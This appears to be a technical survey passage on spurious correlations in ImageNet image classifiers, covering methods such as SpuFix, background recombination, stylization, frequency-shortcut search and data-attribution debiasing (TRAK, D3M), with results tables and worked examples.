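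| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet-1k | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B, then ImageNet-1k | 88.2% | 0.912 |

These scores probably exaggerate how often an ordinary picture of a feeder misleads a network, because every photograph in the set had already misled at least two classifiers. But a network can also have a high AUC and still make many errors, because AUC only compares probabilities. The ConvNeXt-L trained on both datasets had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill" but predicted "quill" for more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting without a quill. For "puck", its AUC was 0.69, and it predicted "puck" for every photograph of ice hockey without a visible puck.

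ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet whose roughly 21,000 classes include flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus (a cue for koalas). Networks pretrained on it relied less on the cues. ViT-B scored 0.850 when trained on ImageNet-1k alone and 0.931 when trained on ImageNet-21k. Further training on ImageNet-1k lowered the score to 0.917, but most of the gain remained. Most other networks followed the same pattern, though two Swin transformers scored higher after the further training.

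Separate labels for the cues plausibly helped, since a network can't treat a feeder as a hummingbird if "bird feeder" is another possible answer. But ImageNet-21k also has many more images, and CLIP did about as well after training on captioned pictures from the web. Extra labels also did not fully solve the problem. ImageNet-21k has separate classes for flags and flagpoles, but networks trained on it still had trouble telling them apart.

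### SpuFix

Neuhaus and colleagues considered deleting the training images that contain a cue or giving them less weight. They judged this infeasible because someone would have to label the images of every affected class again. Sorting the images by $\alpha_l$ would speed this up but still leave a lot of manual work. They changed the network instead, with a method they call SpuFix:

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l(x),\, 0\}$$

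Here $f_k(x)$ is the original score for class $k$ and $S_k$ is the set of its spurious directions. In the invented example, SpuFix would subtract 1.96 from the image's hummingbird score. It ignores negative contributions, so the absence of a feeder doesn't raise the score. Unlike P-ClArC, which removes a direction from the features for all classes, SpuFix changes only the affected class's score, so a water jet can still count toward "fountain" when it no longer counts toward "fireboat".

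SpuFix needs no retraining or new labels, and it also works on other networks. For each spurious direction, it finds the direction in the new network's features that varies most closely with $\alpha_l$ across the class's training images.

| Network | Mean AUC before and after SpuFix | Ordinary accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 0.630 → 0.763 | 57.4% → 56.8% |
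| ResNet-101 | 0.748 → 0.795 | 82.8% → 82.8% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 → 0.907 | 87.1% → 87.1% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet-21k first | 0.917 → 0.925 | 86.0% → 85.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet-21k first | 0.910 → 0.913 | 87.0% → 87.0% |

The original network improved most; its AUC for "flagpole" rose from 0.279 to 0.819. In most other networks the average AUC rose by less than 0.02, probably because the matched directions are only approximate. Accuracy fell by more than 0.1 points only in versions of ResNet-50. Part of that loss is harmless because some validation images of pucks and balance beams no longer show the object after cropping, so the network could only have classified them correctly by using the cue.

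The test is somewhat circular, since the researchers used $\alpha_l$ both to select the photographs and to correct the scores. They therefore also collected ten new pictures each of feeders, Venetian-style canals (the cue for "gondola") and US flags, chosen without using any network. SpuFix reduced the original network's wrong predictions from 6 to 3 for hummingbirds, 8 to 4 for gondolas and 7 to 0 for flagpoles. Thirty pictures is a small sample, but the effect is not just a product of how Spurious ImageNet was put together.

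### Classes with nothing but spurious cues

In 15 classes, the workers who labeled features for Singla and colleagues judged all five of the most important features spurious. These classes include "ski", "snorkel", "puck", "space bar", "seat belt", "balance beam" and "howler monkey". Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) made a separate dataset of them, *Hard ImageNet*, which researchers have since also used to test data pruning.

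The earlier *Salient ImageNet* had already found networks that used the surroundings more than the object. It describes a standard ResNet-50 with 95.4% accuracy on pictures of drakes (male ducks). Adding mild noise to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on a core region such as the head lowered it by at most 4.6. The difference is large, although the comparison isn't exact because the spurious and core tests did not always use the same images.

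For the 15 classes, Moayeri and colleagues paid workers to outline the object in 19,097 training images and 750 validation images. The objects are small and often far from the center, so the usual cropping removes large parts of some and all of others. Pucks are small, and skis are so long and thin that any square picture of them contains a lot of background.

The researchers used the outlines to remove the object and check whether the prediction changed. They grayed out the object, grayed out the whole rectangle around it, or covered the rectangle with a neighboring piece of the picture. With each method, a vision transformer still predicted the original class for more than half of the images, several times the rate for a comparison set of 20 more typical ImageNet classes. The network has to choose some class, and "ski" is a reasonable guess for a skier on snow whose skis are missing. The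 result shows that the surroundings are enough for a correct prediction, but it doesn't show that the network makes no use of skis when they are visible.

### Ranking images by the strength of the cue

Moayeri and colleagues also ranked each class's training images by how strongly they activated each of the five spurious features, then sorted them by average rank. The lowest-ranked images showed skis without snow, snorkels without people or water, and howler monkeys without trees. A standard ResNet-50 classified these images much less accurately than the highest-ranked ones.

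Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, extended this to all 357 classes with a known spurious feature. They define the *spuriosity* of image $x$ in class $c$ as

$$\frac{1}{|S(c)|} \sum_{i \in S(c)} \frac{r_i(x) - \mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

where $S(c)$ is the set of spurious features of the class, $r_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the image, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are its mean and standard deviation over the class. An image with a spuriosity of 1 has cues that are, on average, one standard deviation stronger than usual.

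The researchers then compared accuracy on the ten validation images with the highest spuriosity in each class and the ten with the lowest. All 89 networks they tested did worse on the low-spuriosity images, by 10 to 30 percentage points. Other factors may explain some of this gap, since a picture of skis indoors may also show them from an unusual angle. But the same classes tended to have large gaps in every network. The average correlation between two networks' gaps across classes was 0.69, and the variance between classes was 3.1 times the variance between networks. Wang and colleagues conclude that reliance on spurious cues depends far more on the training data than on the training method.

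In 15.7% of the classes, accuracy was instead lower when the spurious cue was prominent. For car wheels, it was 54.2 points lower when the body of a car was prominent, because networks then tended to predict a type of car. Deleting the pictures without a visible car would therefore make little sense, and the pictures with one may need a different label.

### The same images with different training

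*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to the training method. Vision transformers divide an image into patches, called tokens, and can work with some of them missing. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues could therefore leave tokens out instead of covering part of the image with gray, which could itself confuse the network.

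Their network, ViT-B/16, divides an image into 196 tokens. They removed one token at a time and recorded how far the probability of the correct class fell. Then they compared the tokens inside the rectangle that ImageNet's annotators had drawn around the object with those outside it:

$$\text{M-TSI} = \frac{\text{largest fall from removing a token outside the rectangle}}{\text{largest fall from removing a token inside it}}$$

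If removing the most important outside token lowers the probability by 10 points and removing the most important inside token lowers it by 5, the score is 2. A score above 1 means the network's most important token lies outside the rectangle. A second measure, A-TSI, uses averages instead of maximums.

Kang and colleagues compared three versions of the network that shared an architecture. One had ordinary supervised training. DINO was first trained without labels to match the output of a second network, and MAE was first trained to fill in hidden parts of images. The table shows averages for the 26,317 validation images that all three classified correctly, excluding images that the object almost fills.

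| Training | M-TSI | A-TSI |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| DINO | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| MAE | 0.68 | 0.61 |

DINO's scores were little more than half the others'. The difference was much smaller on images that at least one network got wrong (0.83 for DINO's M-TSI, compared with 0.94 and 0.84). However, "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" had the three highest M-TSI scores in all three networks on the correctly classified images. This fits the *Spuriosity Rankings* result reasonably well. The data seem to determine which classes have the problem, while the training method affects how severe it is.

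The rectangle is only an approximate guide to the core features. In one picture of rapeseed it surrounds a few plants and in another the whole field, so a network that relies on the same yellow flowers in both can get very different scores. Removing one token at a time also underestimates how much the network relies on cues that cover many tokens. If snow fills half the picture, removing one token of it barely affects the network.

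### How much of a class deletion would remove

Deleting images with feeders would be feasible for hummingbirds. In a class of 1,300 images, removing every picture with a clearly visible feeder would delete about 195, and also removing those that show part of a feeder would bring the total to about 390. Deleting only some of these images would not break the correlation, since feeders appear in no other class of the training set. Even deleting all of them might not be enough, because feeders often have parts that imitate red flowers, which are also a cue for hummingbirds.

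The classes in *Hard ImageNet* are more difficult. Nobody has published a count of how many ski pictures show snow, but suppose the share is 95%. Deleting every picture with snow would leave 65 of 1,300 images. Keeping an equal number with snow would leave 130, a tenth of the class, and snow would still be far more common with skis than in most other classes. An even split without deleting anything would require 1,170 new pictures of skis without snow. Wang and colleagues point out that collecting more ski pictures indiscriminately would not help, because most of them would also show snow. A useful photograph of a space bar without the rest of the keyboard is hard to imagine.

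A version of deletion that takes less compute retrains only a network's last layer on the selected images. Wang and colleagues did this for five networks, using the 100 training images with the lowest spuriosity in each of the 357 classes. This cut the accuracy gap by 10 to 20 points, to below 5, and lowered ordinary accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random images per class did not close the gap, so the choice of images mattered, not just their number. But the gap shrank partly because the networks became less accurate on images with strong cues.

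Moayeri and colleagues also retrained only the last layer, using the 100 highest-ranked and 100 lowest-ranked images from each of their 15 classes. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 classifying images into only these classes.

| Images for the last layer | Accuracy on intact images | Original class predicted with the object grayed out |
|---|---|---|
| All training images | 94.25% | 75.94% |
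| 200 per class, balanced by rank | 94.39% | 73.53% |
| The same, with noise outside the object and a penalty on using that region | 91.31% | 72.59% |

Balancing lowered the second figure by only 2.4 points, probably because the lowest-ranked images have the weakest cues in the class but may still contain some. If only 65 ski pictures lack snow, 35 of the lowest 100 must still contain it. The experiment also has no control with 200 random images per class.

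Editing avoids the shortage of suitable photographs. Singla and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet images with random noise added outside the core features:

$$x^* = x + z \odot (1 - c)$$

Here $z$ is the noise, $c$ is a mask with values near 1 on the core features, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The method combined this with a penalty on sensitivity to the noisy region. Accuracy with noise outside the core features rose by about 12 points, and ordinary accuracy rose by 0.58. But training and testing used the same kind of noise, so some of the gain may only be better tolerance of noise. The method also had no core masks for the 15 hardest classes, whose labeled features were all spurious.

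Another option is to paste objects onto new backgrounds. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) cut objects out of ImageNet pictures, filled the holes and pasted the objects back at different sizes and positions. When the object was centered and filled a quarter of the picture, a ResNet-50 classified 65.9% of images correctly with the original background and 46.6% with a background from another image. When the object filled a sixteenth of the picture, accuracy was 38.6% and 8.7%. They also built a training set from such images and report that existing remedies brought little improvement in the worst groups. They kept the difficult combinations rare, at 80 of 400 images per class, to imitate ImageNet, so this result does not show what a balanced set could achieve.

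None of these researchers retrained a network on new photographs of objects without the things that usually appear with them. Spurious ImageNet contains photographs of a cue without its object, but Neuhaus and colleagues used them only for testing. They could serve as training images if ImageNet-1k had labels for them, but a picture of a feeder with no bird doesn't belong to any of its 1,000 classes.

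## Backgrounds, textures and frequency patterns

Researchers can delete the pictures that contain a bird feeder, but they cannot remove background and texture cues this way, because every photograph has a background and every object has a surface texture. They have edited the images instead.

### Swapping backgrounds in ImageNet-9

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much networks rely on backgrounds. They grouped 370 of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog", "insect" and "vehicle", and called the result ImageNet-9. It has 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class. They used an algorithm to trace each object's outline, starting from the rectangles annotators had drawn. They could then remove the object, or paste it onto a background from another image of the same class or from a random class.

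Networks trained only on backgrounds classified 40 to 50% of the ordinary test images correctly, when guessing would give 11%. Backgrounds therefore contain a lot of information about the class, but this does not show that a normally trained network uses it. To test that, Xiao and colleagues defined

$$\text{BG-Gap} = \text{accuracy with same-class backgrounds} - \text{accuracy with random backgrounds}$$

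Both accuracies are measured on pasted objects, so rough edges should affect them about equally. For a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet, they were 82.3% and 76.3%, a gap of 6.0 points. The model scored 96.2% on the intact images, so the pasting itself lowered accuracy by about 14 points, more than twice as much as the wrong background did. A ResNet-50 trained only on the nine broad classes had a larger gap of 14.3 points. Neither the finer classes nor the larger size of the full ImageNet explained much of the difference.

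The average also does not show how misleading the worst backgrounds are. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one of the available backgrounds made a network predict the background's class.

Xiao and colleagues then trained networks on the edited images. The table shows accuracy on four kinds of test image.

| Training images | Intact | Same-class background | Random background | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
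| Intact | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 40.5% |
| Same-class backgrounds | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% | 41.6% |
| Random backgrounds | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 14.6% |
| Intact, about four times as many | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 43.6% |

Training on random backgrounds closed the gap completely and raised accuracy on random backgrounds by 18 points, but it lowered accuracy on intact images by almost 13. Xiao and colleagues describe this drop as a tradeoff for robustness to backgrounds. The second row suggests that crude editing caused most of it. Training on objects pasted onto same-class backgrounds, which remain informative, already lowered accuracy on intact images by 11 points, and randomizing the backgrounds lowered it by only another 2.

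The last row is less favorable to editing. A network trained on four times as many ordinary photographs was more accurate on random backgrounds than the network trained on random backgrounds. It was also more accurate on all the other test images that contained the object, though it still depended on the background, with a gap of 14 points.

### When the background is useful evidence

Xiao and colleagues also compared predictions image by image. For about 35% of the test images, the normally trained network classified the original image correctly but failed when the object was pasted onto a random background. For only 3%, the original background caused an error on an object the network could otherwise recognize. The 35% probably overstates how often the network needed the original background, because the pasting itself must have caused some of those errors. Even so, backgrounds in photographs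 like ImageNet's help classification much more often than they hurt it.

The background is still a spurious cue by the definitions used here, because water does not make an animal a seal. Whether a classifier should ignore it depends on where people will use the classifier. Suppose a distant head in the water looks equally like a seal's or a dog's, and 90% of such heads in the training images belong to seals. A classifier that uses the water will be right 90% of the time on similar photographs, and one that ignores it only 50%. At a beach where 80% of the swimming animals are dogs, the first classifier would be right only 20% of the time, so ignoring the water would be better.

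A good classifier doesn't need the water in the background to recognize a clearly visible animal. Removing the background therefore lowers accuracy mainly on pictures where the object is small, blurred or partly hidden. People also use the surroundings in such cases.

### Small objects and objects away from the center

ImageNet has few pictures of this kind, so its validation set gives little indication of how networks handle them. Fatima and colleagues, whose edited images showed that a random background does more harm when the object is small, also measured the position and size of the objects in each class. Their center score is the average over all objects of

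$$1 - \max(|\Delta x|, |\Delta y|)$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the horizontal and vertical distances from the center of the image to the center of the object. If we measure these as fractions of the image's width and height, an object 0.3 to the right of the center and 0.1 above it scores 0.7. The size score is the average share of the image that the object's rectangle fills. In most classes the objects are close to the center, and on average they fill about half the picture.

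The objects were then erased and the holes filled. Networks tended to recognize a class from the rest of the image more often when objects of that class were usually small and off-center. The correlation was weak, but it agrees with the findings on skis and pucks.

The next table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 that scores 80.2% on the ordinary validation set.

| Object's share of the image | Position | Own background | Random background |
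|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | Center | 72.4% | 55.9% |
| One quarter | Corner | 70.2% | 55.6% |
| One sixteenth | Center | 45.8% | 11.8% |
| One sixteenth | Corner | 36.7% | 6.8% |

An object's position mattered less than its size. Shrinking an object also destroys detail, so some of the loss on small objects is unrelated to backgrounds.

Standard augmentation, such as erasing parts of images or blending two together, did not solve the problem. It raised another ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy from 76.1% to 80.3%, but the model's accuracy on quarter-size objects in a corner against a random background fell from 46.6% to 36.4%.

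Fatima and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on edited images, most of them easy, with medium or large objects on their own backgrounds. Accuracy on the hardest groups, with small or medium objects on random backgrounds, rose from 16.5% to 57.6%. Retraining the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group then raised it only to 59.8% and lowered accuracy on the easy groups by 2.4 points. A method that repeats misclassified images did worse than plain fine-tuning, at 46.5%.

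Changing the mix of images worked better. Fine-tuning on equal numbers of images from every group gave 54.5% accuracy on the smallest objects in a corner with a random background. For small centered objects, the accuracy gap between the two kinds of background fell to 8 points. Part of this improvement may be specific to the test, because the same editing process produced the training and test images, and the network could adapt to the visible edges that process left.

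### Recombining objects and backgrounds across ImageNet-1k

Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025), in *ForAug*, applied background swapping to all 1,000 classes. They prepared the images once:

1. A segmentation model looks for the labeled object from a text description such as "a sorrel, a type of horse", and proposes up to three outlines.
2. An inpainting model removes the object and fills the hole.
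3. Six classifiers score each pair of cut-out object and filled background, and the best pair is kept.

Xiao and colleagues had avoided inpainting models because a model might learn from photographs to fill a hole in a flower with an insect. The third step guards against this. Apart from a term that discourages very large outlines, the score is

$$\log p_{\text{object}} + \log(1 - p_{\text{background}})$$

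where the two $p$ are the average probabilities that the classifiers give to the correct class when they see only the object or only the background. An outline with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 scores −0.46, and one with 0.8 and 0.05 scores −0.27. The second wins, because its background reveals less about the class.

During training, a program pastes each object onto a random background from any class, at a random position and a varying size. It also mixes in a growing share of original photographs. The preparation took just under 30 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, roughly twice the time needed to train ViT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer. The pasting slowed training by about 1%.

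The table compares networks trained without and with this method. The last two columns give the drop in accuracy when a centered object's own background is replaced with a random one. The test images for these columns were made with Fatima and colleagues' procedure.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet-R | Loss, quarter-size objects | Loss, sixteenth-size objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
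| ViT-S | 79.1% → 81.4% | 41.6% → 49.8% | 15.7 → 9.7 | 30.2 → 26.7 |
| ViT-B | 77.6% → 81.1% | 38.4% → 48.7% | 18.4 → 10.0 | 23.9 → 23.9 |
| ViT-L | 75.3% → 79.8% | 36.8% → 46.0% | 19.7 → 10.7 | 18.0 → 20.1 |
| DeiT-S (ViT-S with stronger standard augmentation) | 80.1% → 80.0% | 43.0% → 43.8% | 14.5 → 10.9 | 33.2 → 29.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 79.4% → 80.4% | 42.3% → 46.3% | 17.4 → 15.0 | 27.4 → 27.6 |

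Most of Nauen and colleagues' networks became more accurate on ordinary images, and none became noticeably less accurate, unlike the networks trained on ImageNet-9's random backgrounds. Nauen's networks also relied less on the background when the object was large. For small objects, the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of background hardly changed, and in ViT-L it grew, although accuracy rose on both. Accuracy also depended less on the object's position in nine of the ten networks, all but DeiT-S.

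ViT-S reached 81.2% accuracy when it trained on a mix of original photographs and recombined images, but only 68.7% when it trained on recombined images alone, about 10 points less than with ordinary training. This is further evidence that the large accuracy drop in ImageNet-9 came mostly from training on only edited images.

Breaking the link between class and background explains only part of the gain in ordinary accuracy. When Nauen and colleagues used backgrounds from the same class, ViT-S improved from 79.1% to 80.7%. Using backgrounds from all classes added another 0.7 points. Most of the gain therefore came from varying the object's size and position and the particular background, which also discourages a network from memorizing its training images. DeiT-S and DeiT-B, which already had strong augmentation, gained nothing in ordinary accuracy.

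### Replacing texture with paint

Texture is harder to separate from the object, because it covers the object. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested how much networks depend on texture in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which gives one picture the texture of another, to make 1,280 images, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks then assigned each image to one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time.

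To weaken texture as a cue, Geirhos and colleagues gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. The resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, mostly preserves outlines, but its textures do not indicate the class. They checked this with a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The correct class was among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time on ordinary images, but 10.0% of the time when it was trained and tested on stylized images.

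A ResNet-50 trained on stylized images chose shape 81% of the time. The table shows what happened to other measures.

| Training images for ResNet-50 | Ordinary accuracy | Error on ImageNet-C (lower is better) | Object detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.1% | 76.7 | 70.7 |
| Stylized | 60.2% | 77.3 | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 69.3 | 74.0 |
| Both, then original again | 76.7% | 73.8 | 75.1 |

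Training only on stylized images lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 points and did not improve the overall result on ImageNet-C. The network was more accurate on images with noise but less accurate on those with most kinds of blur. Adding the original images to the training set recovered most of the ordinary accuracy and gave the best result on ImageNet-C. Further training on the originals recovered the rest but erased more than half of the gain on ImageNet-C.

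The final network's accuracy of 76.7% is slightly higher than the original network's, but this is weak evidence that stylization improves accuracy on ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues started with a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it for another 45 passes through the stylized and original images and 60 through the originals alone. A fair control would have been the same starting network trained on ordinary photographs for just as long.

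It is also debatable whether removing texture counts as removing a spurious cue. An elephant's skin is part of the elephant, so its texture is a core feature by the definitions used here. Networks may still rely on texture too much, since noise and weather disturb it more easily than shape, but removing it discards real evidence about the object. Li and colleagues also found that texture and background edits can strengthen the watermark shortcut, so neither is a general solution to shortcut learning.

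### Searching for frequency shortcuts

Some texture-like cues are too subtle to see in the photographs. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones for gradual changes in brightness to fine ones for detail. A *frequency shortcut* is a small set of these patterns, or frequencies, that is enough for a network to recognize a class.

In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang and colleagues search in stages for the frequencies that give a network the lowest loss on each class. They divide the frequency range into large patches and repeatedly select 60% of them at random. For each selection, they filter the training images to keep only those frequencies and measure the network's loss on every class. The selections with the lowest loss for a class go to the next stage, which divides them into smaller patches and again keeps 60%. After six stages,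 $0.6^6 \approx 4.7\%$ of the frequencies are left.

An earlier method removed one frequency at a time and examined each class separately. Wang and colleagues estimate that it would need 354 days for ResNet-18 on ImageNet-1k. Their own method took 9.2 days on the same type of GPU. It tests each selection of frequencies on all classes in parallel and skips most possible combinations. It can also find frequencies that matter only in combination. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it found strong shortcuts in six classes, compared with two for the earlier method.

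They count a class as affected if the network still recognizes more than a chosen share of its images from the remaining frequencies.

| Network | More than 10% recognized | More than 50% | More than 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 421 classes | 33 | 1 |
| ViT-B | 520 classes | 54 | 1 |
| CCT, a compact transformer | 781 classes | 142 | 3 |

Weak frequency shortcuts are therefore common, but very strong ones are rare. In the strongest case, the class "window screen", ResNet-18 recognized 66% of the intact images and 94% of the filtered ones. But a window screen is a fine mesh, so the frequencies left after filtering may well describe the object itself.

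Networks did better on the affected classes than on the others in test sets that preserve texture, such as ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-C. The same was true under small adversarial changes. Networks did worse on the affected classes in ImageNet-R and performed similarly on both groups in sketches. These comparisons are between different classes, so some of the difference may arise because classes with a distinctive texture are easier to recognize in photographs.

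A network that learns frequency shortcuts can still learn other features. CCT had far more classes affected by these shortcuts than ResNet-50 and about the same ordinary accuracy, but it scored 57.7% on ImageNet-C, compared with 48.9% for ResNet-50.

People cannot pick out the relevant frequencies in an ordinary photograph, so they cannot remove these cues by inspecting the training images. Filtering out a fixed list of frequencies might not work either, because Wang and colleagues found different sets of frequencies that produced similar-looking patterns when they repeated their searches on small photographs. For ImageNet-1k, they studied networks that others had trained, so they did not test whether editing the training images would remove the shortcuts.

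### Blurring every face

In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) edited the images for privacy, but their experiment also shows how much a large, careful edit reduces network performance. They ran a face detector, had human workers correct its results, and found 562,626 faces in 243,198 images, 17% of the total. They trained 15 networks from scratch, three times each, on the original images, on images with blurred faces and on images with gray rectangles over the faces. They tested each network on validation images edited in the same way.

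Blurring lowered top-1 accuracy by 0.7 points on average, and gray rectangles lowered it by 0.9. Top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the top five guesses, fell by 0.4 and 0.7 points, respectively. Networks trained on blurred images did about as well as the others when Yang and colleagues fine-tuned them to recognize scenes or detect objects.

Losses were larger than average where a face overlaps the object. Top-five accuracy fell by 8.9 points for "harmonica", 8.7 for "mask" and 6.0 for "snorkel". Top-one accuracy fell by 12.8 points for "Eskimo dog" and rose by 16.9 for "Siberian husky", although most pictures of either breed contain no human face. The breeds look so similar that the retrained networks merely ranked "Siberian husky" first more often, and top-five accuracy barely changed. Researchers who measure accuracy only on the class they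 cleaned could mistake such a shift for an effect of the cleaning.

Replacing every background could cause a larger average loss than the small one from blurring faces, since most images have no face and the blurred areas are usually small. Blurring also may not remove faces as a cue. They appear in 59% of clothing images but only 2% of bird images, and a network can still learn that a blurred patch often accompanies clothing.

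## Deleting the few images that do most harm

The deletion methods described so far choose images by what they show or how easy they are to classify, without measuring how much each image contributes to a network's errors. *Data attribution* estimates that contribution by scoring each training image's effect on the network's output for a particular test image. Researchers can then delete the most harmful images and retrain.

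### The effect of one training image

Let $f(z; S)$ be a network's output for test image $z$ after training on the set $S$, for example its confidence in the correct class. The effect of training image $i$ is the change from leaving it out:

$$f(z; S) - f(z; S \setminus \{i\})$$

A negative value means the network does better on $z$ without image $i$. Measuring this exactly for all of ImageNet would require training 1.28 million additional networks, each with a different image left out. Even that might not be enough, because two networks trained on the same images also differ by chance.

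Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, estimate the effects of all the images together. They train many networks, each on a random half of the training set, and record every network's output for $z$. Then they fit a linear formula that predicts the output from the list of images in the subset $S'$:

$$f(z; S') \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S'} \theta_i$$

This formula is the *datamodel* for $z$, and the weight $\theta_i$ is the estimated effect of image $i$. If $\theta_0$ is 1 and three training images have weights of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.4, the predicted output is 1.3 with all three and 1.7 without the third. The fit includes a penalty on the size of the weights that sets many of them to zero, since a prediction probably depends on only some of the training images. Each test image needs its own datamodel, but the same networks are used to fit all of them.

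The formula assumes that the effect of deleting several images equals the sum of their individual effects, which is not always true. If the training set contains two copies of a picture, deleting either one may change little, but deleting both may change a lot.

Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of the CIFAR-10 training set. They could train 40,000 a day on a machine with eight GPUs. They found that for about half of the test images, deleting fewer than 200 well-chosen images from the 50,000 in the training set was enough to make newly trained networks misclassify the test image.

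### TRAK, a cheaper approximation

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, reduced the number of networks from thousands to about a hundred. Their method treats a trained network as if its output were a linear function of its parameters. The gradient of the output describes how the output for an image would change if each parameter changed slightly. Since a network has millions of parameters, TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to compress it into a much shorter list $\phi$, 15,000 numbers long for ImageNet. The effect of training image $i$ on test image $z$ is then approximately

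$$\tau_i(z) = \phi(z)^T \left(\Phi^T \Phi\right)^{-1} \phi_i \,(1 - p_i)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the compressed gradient of training image $i$, $\Phi$ is the matrix of all these gradients, and $p_i$ is the probability the network assigns to the image's label. TRAK averages the parts of this formula over networks trained on random subsets and sets the smallest scores to zero.

Suppose the gradients have only two entries and the matrix in the middle has no effect. If $\phi(z) = (2, 1)$ and $\phi_i = (0.5, -2)$, their product is −1, so training on the image lowers the output for the test image. The score is −0.7 if $p_i$ is 0.3, but only −0.01 if $p_i$ is 0.99. Images that the network already classifies with confidence have little effect on its output for other images, so the most harmful images are likely to be hard to classify.

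Park and colleagues tested the scores by training networks on 100 random halves of the training set and comparing the predicted order of the networks' outputs with the actual order. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match perfectly, and 0 means the predictions are useless. The table gives the results and the computation required for ResNet-18 on all of ImageNet-1k.

| Method | Networks trained | Time on one A100 GPU | Rank correlation |
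|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 100 | 2,920 minutes (2 days) | 0.188 |
| Datamodels | 30,000 | 525,000 minutes (1 year) | 0.145 |
| Influence functions, an older approximation | 20 | More than 100,000 minutes (10 weeks) | 0.037 |
| TracIn, which compares gradients during training | 1 | 76 minutes | 0.008 |

At the datamodels' rate of 17.5 minutes per network, training one network without each ImageNet image in turn would take about 43 years. TRAK makes attribution practical, but its correlation of 0.188 is low, and the score for any single pair of images is unreliable. Averaging over many test images should cancel some of the error. Training even more networks can make datamodels more accurate than TRAK.

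Attribution can help find shortcuts as well as the images behind them. An earlier study used datamodels to compare networks trained with and without standard augmentation on 17 broad ImageNet classes, and found that those trained with augmentation used spider webs to recognize spiders. Park and colleagues found the same shortcut with TRAK, using about a hundredth of the computation.

### D3M

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, use TRAK to raise worst-group accuracy. The method needs labels for the cue in a small validation set but not in the training set:

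1. Train networks in the standard way and compute TRAK scores for the validation images.
2. For each training image $i$ and each group $g$, average the scores over the group's validation images. This gives $\tau_i(g)$, the image's estimated effect on the group.
3. Combine these effects into one number, giving more weight to groups with a higher loss $\ell_g$:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\, \tau_i(g)}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}}$$

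4. Delete every training image with a negative $A_i$ and train a new network on the rest.

Suppose two groups have losses of 1.2 and 0.2, which give them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. A training image that lowers the first group's output by 0.03 and raises the second's by 0.05 has an $A_i$ of about −0.008, so D3M deletes it, even though its unweighted average effect is positive.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on four small datasets. In the first, the task is to tell young celebrities from old ones, and the cue is gender. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" often accompany contradictions.

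| Method | Labels for the cue | CelebA, age | CelebA, blond hair | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 56.7% | 45.9% | 57.9% | 67.2% |
| Deleting at random until groups are equal | Training and validation | 68.5% | 88.3% | 85.5% | 67.8% |
| Minimizing the worst group's loss | Training and validation | 74.8% | 90.6% | 72.5% | 77.7% |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced validation images | Validation | 70.4% | 88.4% | 89.0% | 74.7% |
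| D3M | Validation | 75.6% | 90.0% | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| Auto-D3M | None | 76.0% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 75.0% |

The age dataset has 40,000 images of old men and young women and 10,000 of young men and old women, so making the groups equal means deleting 30,000 images. Jain and colleagues report that D3M did better while deleting 2.4 times fewer, which would be 12,500. Elsewhere they give the number as 10,000, or three times fewer. The figures may differ because deleting every image with a negative $A_i$ removes slightly more than the best number. Both figures are at least a fifth of the training set, so the harmful images were a substantial minority.

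D3M also did better than deleting equal numbers of images at random. The average of the four group accuracies rose too, from 78.0% to 81.1%, so the worst group did not improve merely at the expense of the others.

Many of the most harmful images were mislabeled. Images labeled as young people with gray hair had some of the lowest scores, and in some of them the hair was platinum blond. Deleting all the images in five such categories raised worst-group accuracy to 68.4%, a gain a little over half as large as D3M's. Some of D3M's improvement may therefore come from removing label errors rather than from weakening the link between age and gender. Removing these errors is still a useful difference from AFLite, which tends to keep mislabeled images.

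### Four ImageNet classes

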